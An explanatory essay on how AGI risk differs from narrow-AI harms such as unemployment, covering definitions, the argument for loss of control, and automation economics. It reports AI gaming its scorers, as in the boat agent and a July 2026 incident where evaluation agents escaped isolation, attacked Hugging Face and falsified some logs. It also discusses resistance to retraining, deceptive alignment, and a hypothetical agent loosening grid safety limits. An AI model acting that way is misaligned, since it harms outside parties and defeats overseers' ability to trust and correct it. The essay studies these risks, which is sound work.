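# How the risks of artificial general intelligence differ from narrow-AI harms such as technological unemployment, and where the two overlap

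## What do narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean, and where do today's systems fall?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. One old worry about AI is technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply or better. A larger worry is that engineers will build a system more capable than themselves, that it will pursue aims nobody intended, and that people will no longer be able to correct it or shut it down. Writers who study such a disaster have often treated job loss as a separate, milder subject. The usual shorthand is that narrow AI takes jobs, while general AI might take control from people. Whether that is accurate depends first on what "narrow" and "general" mean.

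Narrow AI performs well in one domain, or a few related ones, and cannot work outside them. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have played draughts.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including ones that are new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy used this description to distinguish AGI from the AI of their day in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers do not agree that any existing system is AGI.

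The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also allowed for superintelligence within a single domain, and Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give two examples: Deep Blue, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. AI systems have therefore outperformed humans in single domains for decades, but none yet does so in nearly all domains. Some researchers use a stricter definition than Bostrom's. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

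General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many kinds of task, whether or not it counts as AGI. The systems people use now, such as ChatGPT, are of this kind. Some writers treat AGI as the upper end of this class. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes "weak" AGI, which works at the level of an average person; "partial" AGI, which matches experts on most tasks with limited autonomy; and "full" AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual work on its own.

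### Performance against generality

Because AGI has so many meanings, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, tried to fix this by separating two things that the word "general" tends to conflate. These are performance (depth), which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The grid below combines the two and includes some of the paper's examples.

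| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
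| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in English. The tasks are mental, so a system does not need a body, and they include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Systems are rated on what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. To rate as a Competent AGI, a system must at least match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, even if it excels at a few.

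The chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 in the narrow column, and Stockfish, a modern chess program, is at Level 5. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is also at Level 5 because it does that one job better than the world's top scientists.

The grid also shows how widely definitions of AGI differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, which fits Level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to Level 4. Most of the definitions in between fall at Level 2.

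A frontier model of 2026, meaning one of the year's most capable general-purpose models, is much harder to place. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for Level 2, and they judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". On the grid, that puts such a model in the general column at Level 1, with some abilities at every higher level. Among recent feats of AI systems, they list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and an automated search that found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. They cite OpenAI's own accounts for both, so the claims call for some caution, but the Level 1 description, "somewhat better than an unskilled person", still fits such a system poorly.

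The label is odd partly because nobody has built a test to settle whether it applies. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass at each level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, adds that the method for converting human percentiles into levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels. Burnell and colleagues have since proposed dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the best models of 2026 have reached Level 2.

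### Uneven abilities

A more basic problem than the missing test is that the floor rule assumes a system's abilities rise more or less together, and in current models they do not. Researchers call these models jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a frontier model can match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

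The clearest figures come from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who adapted the test batteries that psychologists give to people. They split general intelligence into ten abilities, allotted ten points to each, and let a hundred stand for the range and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The parts are more interesting than the sum:

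| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

A person with GPT-5's profile of scores would need neurological care. The totals are less trustworthy than the profile because they depend on the choice to use equal weights. GPT-5's scores also shouldn't be assumed to apply to its successors, but the gap in memory has persisted beyond 2025. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the text they are given. The researchers say an AGI should be able to learn and retain new skills over time.

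*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, while scores on software tasks are rising rapidly. The robot score doesn't affect whether a model counts as AGI under the grid, which leaves out physical work, but it can help show which jobs machines can do, especially physical ones such as plumbing.

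The uneven abilities of AI systems complicate forecasting as well as labelling. We can safely assume that a person who can prove theorems can also keep track of a conversation and notice a blunder. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such inferences fail for AI systems because the systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, such as monitoring and correcting one's own work. If so, an AI system's success on one task is much weaker evidence of how it will do on the next than a person's success would be.

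The division into narrow and general therefore no longer sorts systems cleanly. Morris and colleagues' grid lists language models twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent narrow AI for short essays and simple code. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), called two models of early 2025 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but too unreliable to leave unsupervised. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose grading generality itself in five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues graded performance carefully but treated generality as either present or absent.

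Sotala and Yampolskiy called the distinction between narrow AI and AGI a simplification in a footnote to their definition of AGI, and said they did not assume the real difference was so clear-cut. Later writers who use the distinction have tended to omit this caveat.

The order in which a system acquires abilities may matter more for the study of risk than whether the system is labelled narrow, general or superintelligent. Morris and colleagues warn that a system which acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and such a system could rank quite low in the general column. Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for an ability that might by itself cause catastrophic damage.

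### Sizes and causes of harm

The literature defines risks less consistently than its confident tone suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that might badly harm people's well-being across the world, with a death toll of at least ten million. An existential risk threatens human extinction or, in the wider sense, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two are far apart, since ten million deaths is roughly one in eight hundred of the people now alive.

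*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) counts an event as a catastrophe only if it ends in human extinction or the end of civilization, and leaves aside lesser damage to humanity's future. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe by the 2015 definition but not by the 2018 one. Unemployment does not meet either definition on its own, though it could ruin hundreds of millions of lives, so an author who adopts either definition has excluded it before making any argument.

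Harms can be classified by cause as well as by size. Misuse occurs when people use an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent emails. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For instance, a program told to raise its test score might delete the tests it was failing. Severe misalignment in a capable system could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

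Some harms fit neither description, because no single actor causes them. For example, a thousand firms might each have sound reasons to replace ten clerks with software, but together they eliminate the jobs that school-leavers would have started in. No one misused the software, and it did what its buyers wanted. Morris and colleagues call such risks structural. Turchin and Denkenberger describe them as arising from the interaction of agents, as in arms races or the overuse of a common pasture, where each party acts rationally but the result is bad for all. They argue that restraining any one party does not help much and that the remedy has to reach the whole of society.

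Job loss is a structural harm in this sense, and Morris and colleagues place it on the same scale of AGI levels as the extreme risks. They expect economic disruption and job displacement at the Expert level, once machines can replace people in a growing number of industries, and concerns about extinction mostly at the two levels above. Below Expert, in their view, the risks come more from what people do with the systems. They also list the disruption of established industries among the risks of using AI merely as a tool, which is possible even with narrow systems. So the harm to workers starts with narrow AI and grows as general systems become more capable.

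### How early texts set unemployment aside

Sotala and Yampolskiy dealt with jobs in one sentence of their introduction, which said that creating AGI could pose challenges of varied severity, such as AGIs outcompeting people in the job market. Their article would focus instead on AGIs that "come to act in ways not intended by their creators". This passage treats competition for jobs as a harm of *general* AI, although the usual shorthand assigns it to narrow AI. It differs from their subject because the machines would be working as intended. They narrowed the field again a few pages later. They granted that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it, and that some of those scenarios could be catastrophic, but they chose to concentrate on systems that cause harm even when their owners mean well.

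They had set jobs aside, but returned to them in one of their two arguments that AGI is dangerous. The first argument assumes a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. In the second, job loss is the first step toward loss of control. Employers replace workers because machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate. Narrow systems need costly redesign for every new task, so the jobs that remain are those that demand flexibility, and the incentive to build AGI grows. AGIs then take over most work and make an increasing number of decisions. Over time, people find it harder to replace them, "even if they no longer remained subservient".

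Turchin and Denkenberger divide AI risks by severity. They complained that public debate concentrates on mild risks, such as unemployment, and on extinction caused by a superintelligence fixated on some arbitrary goal. They wanted to address the risks in between, so their introduction excludes technological unemployment from the article's scope, along with accidents involving self-driving cars and the death of alien civilizations.

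A few pages later, their table of catastrophic risks sorts examples by the power of the AI and by who or what causes the catastrophe. The top entry in the column for the interaction of agents, in the row for narrow AI as it existed in 2018, is "AI-driven Unemployment". The entries below it suggest that its inclusion is deliberate, though it may be a slip: an "ascending non-human economy" for the robotic systems expected next, then robots that replace humans once AI reaches human level, then a cold war between two AIs. Read downwards, the column looks like a progression in which people lose their jobs, then their place in the economy, then everything else, although a table of examples cannot show that one stage leads to the next.

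## Why might general AI pose a different kind of risk from narrow AI?

Writers who set unemployment aside owe their readers a reason for treating the dangers of general AI as a separate kind of risk. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, claimed that machines with general abilities far beyond ours raise issues "quite distinct from any ethical problems arising in current automation". The usual argument for this claim has five steps:

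1. Engineers can test a narrow system over its domain, but they cannot test a general one over everything it might do.
2. A capable system gains from having resources and from staying switched on, almost whatever its goal is.
3. Such a system may therefore resist correction.
4. It may speed up its own development.
5. If people lose control of it, they may never get control back.

Someone can accept the first step and reject the third, so it matters what each one assumes.

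### Testing a system over its domain

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) opens with an imagined harm from narrow AI. A bank uses software to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The software is not given applicants' race, yet it accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. If the program is simple enough to read, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. The harm is serious, but the auditor knows where to look, because the software takes in applications and produces decisions, and a panel of people can judge the same applications.

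Engineers have long made machines safe by this sort of foresight. The designers of a nuclear reactor think through what could go wrong inside it, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and make sure that none of those events ends in disaster. A toaster is designed for bread, so if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire.

This approach was already hard to apply to Deep Blue. There are far too many chess positions for its programmers to have stored a good reply to each, and a program that only repeated their ideas would have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting its moves. They could still predict that the moves would tend to lead to a win, which the rules of chess define exactly, and the worst an unexpected move could do was lose the game.

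A general AI can act across many domains, while a game-playing program is confined to its board. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare general AI with human beings, who do millions of different things to feed themselves, and who walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had dealt with a vacuum. No list of approved actions could cover that range, so the designer has to define good behaviour by its results, allowing any action whose consequences don't harm people. This works only if the system itself can foresee the consequences. Inspectors would then have to check what the system is trying to do, since they could not check what it does in every setting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer to an aircraft engineer who promises that a plane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly.

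This step assumes that people can test narrow systems, which they often fail to do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the test data but was no help in practice. Still, the researchers who caught the failure knew to count missed cases of sepsis, whereas nobody has a list of what to count for a system that might do anything.

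The step also assumes that a system with general abilities will be free to use all of them. A company could restrict a model that can do a thousand jobs to just one. As long as the restriction holds, the model can be tested almost like a narrow system.

### Why almost any goal might lead to a search for power

The second step rests on the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini illustrate it with a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help the system because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying switched on would also help, since the system can't prove anything when it is off. The thesis doesn't cover all goals because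 there are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

The argument requires the system to have goals, though not to be conscious or resent anybody, and theorists dispute whether advanced AI would have them. Joe Carlsmith argues that developers will build goal-directed systems on purpose because they are so useful for complicated tasks, or that training will produce goal-directed behaviour even if nobody intends it. Eric Drexler replies that building advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and desirable. Other theorists have tried to show that any sufficiently advanced system must act as if it were maximizing some quantity, because otherwise others could exploit it. Critics such as Elliott Thornley argue that the connection between avoiding exploitation and maximizing anything is much weaker than that.

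AI systems that seek power won't necessarily get it. Bales and colleagues give three ways they might succeed. They might be far better than people at tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons or trading on the stock market. They might be only competent but very numerous, because software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power to them even if they have no superhuman abilities, as an army does when it lets software control its drones.

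### Correction, self-improvement and permanence

Resistance to correction follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the developers of the theorem prover decide that it spends too much and prepare to retrain it to take cost into account. The retrained system would prove fewer theorems, so the system's present goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining. This matters in practice only if the system recognizes that it is about to be retrained, is able to interfere, and has a goal that extends beyond its current task. A system whose goals expire at the end of each task has much less reason to resist.

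The most troubling form of resistance to correction would be deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after deployment. Its developers would not see the problem until it was difficult to correct.

David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical statement of the fourth step, self-improvement, in a 2010 article. He argued that human-level AI would soon lead to AI that surpasses most people, and that this would soon lead to AI far beyond any of us. His argument depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of systems can design a better one.

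In Bostrom's later version, the speed of progress depends on optimization power, which is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance, which is how hard AI is to improve. Progress is rapid when optimization power is high and recalcitrance is low. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, AI systems begin to supply most of the effort themselves, and each gain then adds to the effort behind the next one.

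The proportionality thesis rests on strong assumptions. Bales and colleagues point out that it makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. If we can only rank systems, "ten percent more intelligent" has no meaning and the thesis cannot be stated. Returns might also diminish, so that each gain in intelligence produces a smaller gain in design skill than the last. Peter Salib has argued that an AI system might decline to improve itself because it would face the same alignment problem that we do and could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Human developers might continue anyway, for commercial or military reasons.

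The wider argument can still hold without this step, because large numbers of ordinary copies, or people who willingly hand over control, might lead to the same outcome.

Permanence receives the least separate discussion. Bales and colleagues describe a conflict in which AI systems disempower people to stop them interfering, and seize resources that people depend on. Extinction from such a conflict would be permanent, but a loss of control would be permanent only if neither people nor AI systems still loyal to them kept enough power to reverse it.

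Mild disagreements about each of the argument's five steps can lead to a large disagreement about its conclusion. As an illustration, if each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a chance of about 33 percent. At 50 percent a step, the chance is about 3 percent. Without the optional step on self-improvement, these figures rise to about 41 and 6 percent. In 2022, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent. Bales and colleagues report little consensus, and recommend that readers treat the arguments as attempts to show that the conclusion is plausible rather than to prove it.

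### One flaw in two systems

Parts of this argument can be checked by observation, because AI systems already pursue the wrong objectives. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more of it. The designer decides what to reward, and the program works out how to earn it. But the reward rarely captures exactly what the designer wants.

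The standard example is an OpenAI agent that played a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents it as a case of a misspecified reward. The designers wanted the boat to win but rewarded it for points. The agent learned to steer in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never reached the finish line. Net Literacy's *From OpenAI Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), a second-hand summary, reports that the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players. The mistake could not affect anything outside the game, because the agent could only steer a boat.

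A correct reward does not guarantee the right goal either. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, but it kept collecting them even where there were no monsters and doing so wasted effort.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a general result that applies to cases like the boat. It calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. A designer would like the programmed reward and the intended reward to be unhackable in this sense. But if the system may adopt any behaviour, including randomized behaviour, the pair is unhackable only if one function is constant, rewarding everything equally and so giving no guidance. If the designer restricts the system to a finite list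 of behaviours, useful unhackable pairs always exist. A rough objective is more likely to be good enough when the system has fewer options.

Ten years after the boat, a similar flaw appeared in much more capable agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

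The agents' apparent motive was surprisingly minor. An unintended fault in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. Instead of failing honestly, the agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists the search for solutions among the less common reasons in his summary of the report.

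Within hours of starting to talk to each other, the agents had found a cheat that would have worked. They did not rely on it, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. They put much of their effort into getting around this check, and attacked an outside company to do so, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built it.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks. This fits an earlier finding in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* that models which cheat in evaluations know that users don't want them to. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small in scale. According to Greenblatt, the agents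 were targeting the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The boat and the agents both pursued a score at the expense of what the score was for. The boat could only go round in circles, while the agents read a research paper about their test, inferred how the grading might work, divided the labour among hundreds of participants and attacked a real company. Information, access and allies are the kind of subgoals that the Instrumental Convergence Thesis predicts, and here they served a goal as minor as passing a test. The case also bears on the idea that a company can make a general system safe by restricting its use, since the agents got past OpenAI's restriction.

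But the case is weak evidence for the later steps. The investigators did not report a lasting ambition beyond passing, or any attempt at self-improvement. Activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended. The incident also doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because it was a test of hacking and a specialized hacking system with the same objective might have behaved in much the same way. Since it was an evaluation and not a training run, the agents must have already had their tendency to chase scores. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate how training produces such motives, among other questions.

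The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact private information, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the security breach extended. OpenAI has separately said that its agents were already communicating in this way during training in May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July.

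### A theorem about competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that correcting bad objectives one at a time, as a programmer could correct the boat's reward, fails for sufficiently capable systems. They study consequentialist objectives, such as "Cure this cancer", which score only the outcome and not how the system brought it about. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because they can reward a system for doing something that no human knows how to do.

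In the model, a designer's true preferences score each outcome from −1 to 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives an approximation. It then learns how the world works and picks the course of action that scores best on the approximation.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network would fall over and leave the world as it was. The "primordial value" is the best expected result from an agent that knows the world thoroughly but pursues a goal chosen without any knowledge of the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored highest under that goal, and the result would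 probably be worthless to us. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

An outcome counts as catastrophic here if it is much worse than having no useful AI at all, and which outcomes meet that standard depends on the setting. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths, unlike Sotala and Yampolskiy's, which requires ten million.

The main theorem gives the least information that the designer must put into the objective to avoid catastrophe:

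information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent aiming at that outcome would achieve it. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the primordial value (with a small correction for its variability) and grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The formula divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach any one safe outcome, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly, about 1/p of them.

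The minimum size of the objective depends entirely on these quantities. With a threshold of 0.5, a corrected primordial value of 0.001 and a p of one in a million, D is about four bits and the objective needs at least four million bits, which is half a megabyte, or roughly a novel in plain text. A designer could supply that, although meeting the minimum does not guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme numbers in mind. For a coding agent, one outcome is an entire future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem establishes the inequality, but the claim that real objectives fall at the extreme end is a judgement about the world, which readers can reasonably dispute.

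An AI can cause harm because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get any change accepted, and the grid would keep running as before. A highly competent agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests, might find that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. There would be fewer outages until a catastrophic blackout occurred. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

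The result assumes that the objective stays fixed once the agent starts learning about the world, that the agent is a thorough maximizer, and that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of any other. The last assumption is untrue of human preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping similar outcomes, but still allows no learning from one group to another. Today's systems are also usually frozen after training and do not explicitly maximize anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems would behave as if they were maximizing something.

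They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Given even a little information about what the designer wants, some approximate objective, optimized to a limited degree, does better than the contemporary value. The proof needs only the mild condition that some of the equally good ignorant policies turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a method of this kind, which balances the proxy reward against closeness to reference behaviour and outperformed existing methods in realistic settings. However, a constrained system may never find the cure for cancer. Developers could also keep updating the objective as they watch the agent work, a case to which the main theorem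 does not apply.

The risk comes from a highly capable agent acting in a world with a vast number of possible outcomes, not from generality itself. A superhuman chess program causes no trouble because a few lines of code specify a win. Generality matters because it takes a system into domains where a few lines of code cannot specify the goal.

### The case for ordinary control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that we must lose control as a result. They distinguish two steps in that argument, first that greater capability gives AI systems power, and second that this power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to see little hope of preventing the first step, so they try to prevent the second by making powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from acquiring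 power.

Most of the means of control already exist in other branches of engineering. Developers can give each program only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit, audit it before and during use, and make its important actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every step, because they expect that person to start approving steps without checking them.

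Their second argument is about how organizations adopt technology. They imagine a robot sent to the shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that people trust a system with major tasks only after it has done well on minor ones, so systems that take orders too literally should never be given major tasks. They also mention the boat agent, and expect agents built that way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world.

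For these reasons they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. By contrast, no measurement we make now can settle whether there will be a nuclear war.

The July incident poses a problem for the second argument. The agents attacked a real company. They failed during testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to come to light, but an outsider still bore some of the consequences. Trials in low-stakes settings can't establish trust if the agents can leave those settings. On the other hand, nobody had put these agents in charge of anything important, and an ordinary security engineer would call the incident a failure of isolation and recommend tighter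 access controls. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations more than their predictions.

They also rely on market forces, since a poorly controlled product is usually a bad product. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit both failed. They admit that market forces did not prevent harm from social media, because it was hard to trace harms to a product and regulators were slow. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large exclusion because armies may have the strongest reasons to hand power to machines.

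The deepest disagreement is about deception. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage, because they can examine the system's internals and use AI to help. Their opponents reply that a superintelligence would defeat any inspection. Which side is right depends largely on whether AI will ever be much more capable than people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't, but the July incident can't settle that question.

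### Philosophers' doubts about power-seeking

Some philosophers object instead that the systems might not seek power in the first place. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenge the Orthogonality Thesis, which accompanies the Instrumental Convergence Thesis and holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. They grant that this may be true if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. But they argue that a system with the richer kind of intelligence that could threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals, and would probably abandon a monstrous one. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without abandoning their monstrous goals.

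Other critics accept that some goals would lead to power-seeking but question whether AI systems will have them. Dmitri Gallow examined the supposedly universal subgoals separately and found that some are plausibly useful for most goals while others are not. Ben Goertzel suspects that the whole thesis seems plausible only because we picture machines as people. He adds that only the goals future systems actually have matter, and that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all restrict these. A claim that is true on average across all possible goals might therefore be irrelevant to the few that developers produce.

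I find it hard to see how the first generation of arguments could answer Goertzel's point without evidence about real systems, and Bales and colleagues recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals AI systems are most likely to have. Gallow's negative results face the same difficulty, because he assumes that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Bales and colleagues add in a footnote that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. In that case, the conclusion wouldn't depend on a thesis about goals in general. Bales and colleagues consider these questions unsettled.

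### Misalignment and job loss compared

The table below compares severe misalignment in an AGI, assuming that the five steps hold, with job loss in particular occupations. The left column is therefore conjecture, while the right column draws on experience with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, although they note that a few groups, such as copywriters and translators, have already lost substantial work. The table does not cover a world in which machines could do nearly all jobs, which would change some entries on the right.

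| | AGI misalignment | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system pursues an aim that its developers and users did not intend. | Employers choose systems that work as intended and cost less than workers. |
| Speed | Unknown. It could be very fast if AI systems improve themselves, and slower if people hand over control bit by bit. | Usually years or decades across an economy, but faster in some occupations. |
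| Warning | Smaller failures may give some, as in July 2026. A deceptive system might give none. | Wages, vacancies and layoffs show it, though it takes time to establish that AI is the cause. |
| Reversibility | Possibly none, if the system can prevent correction or if people die out. | Partial. People can retrain and governments can support them, but some workers never recover their income. |
| Can institutions still respond? | Before the system gains enough power to stop them, and perhaps not afterwards. | Yes, if slowly. Governments, courts and unions keep their powers while the harm unfolds. |

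## What does automation do to jobs, and what changes if machines can do nearly all work?

Economists who study automation usually look at tasks, because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. A bank clerk counts cash, checks signatures, answers questions and reassures customers who have lost their cards. A machine that counts cash leaves the other tasks to the clerk. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of this process and summarized it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their model, making any product requires a range of tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation happens when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before.

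Automation directly lowers the demand for labour by moving tasks from workers to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. The two economists call this the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much money the machine saves. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of output and pays 60 percent of it to workers, for a wage bill of 600. Machines take over a tenth of the workers' tasks, and labour's share falls to 54 percent. Output must then grow by 11 percent, to 1,111, to bring the wage bill back to 600. A machine that costs only slightly less than the person it replaces won't produce that much growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and the self-checkout till is a popular example.

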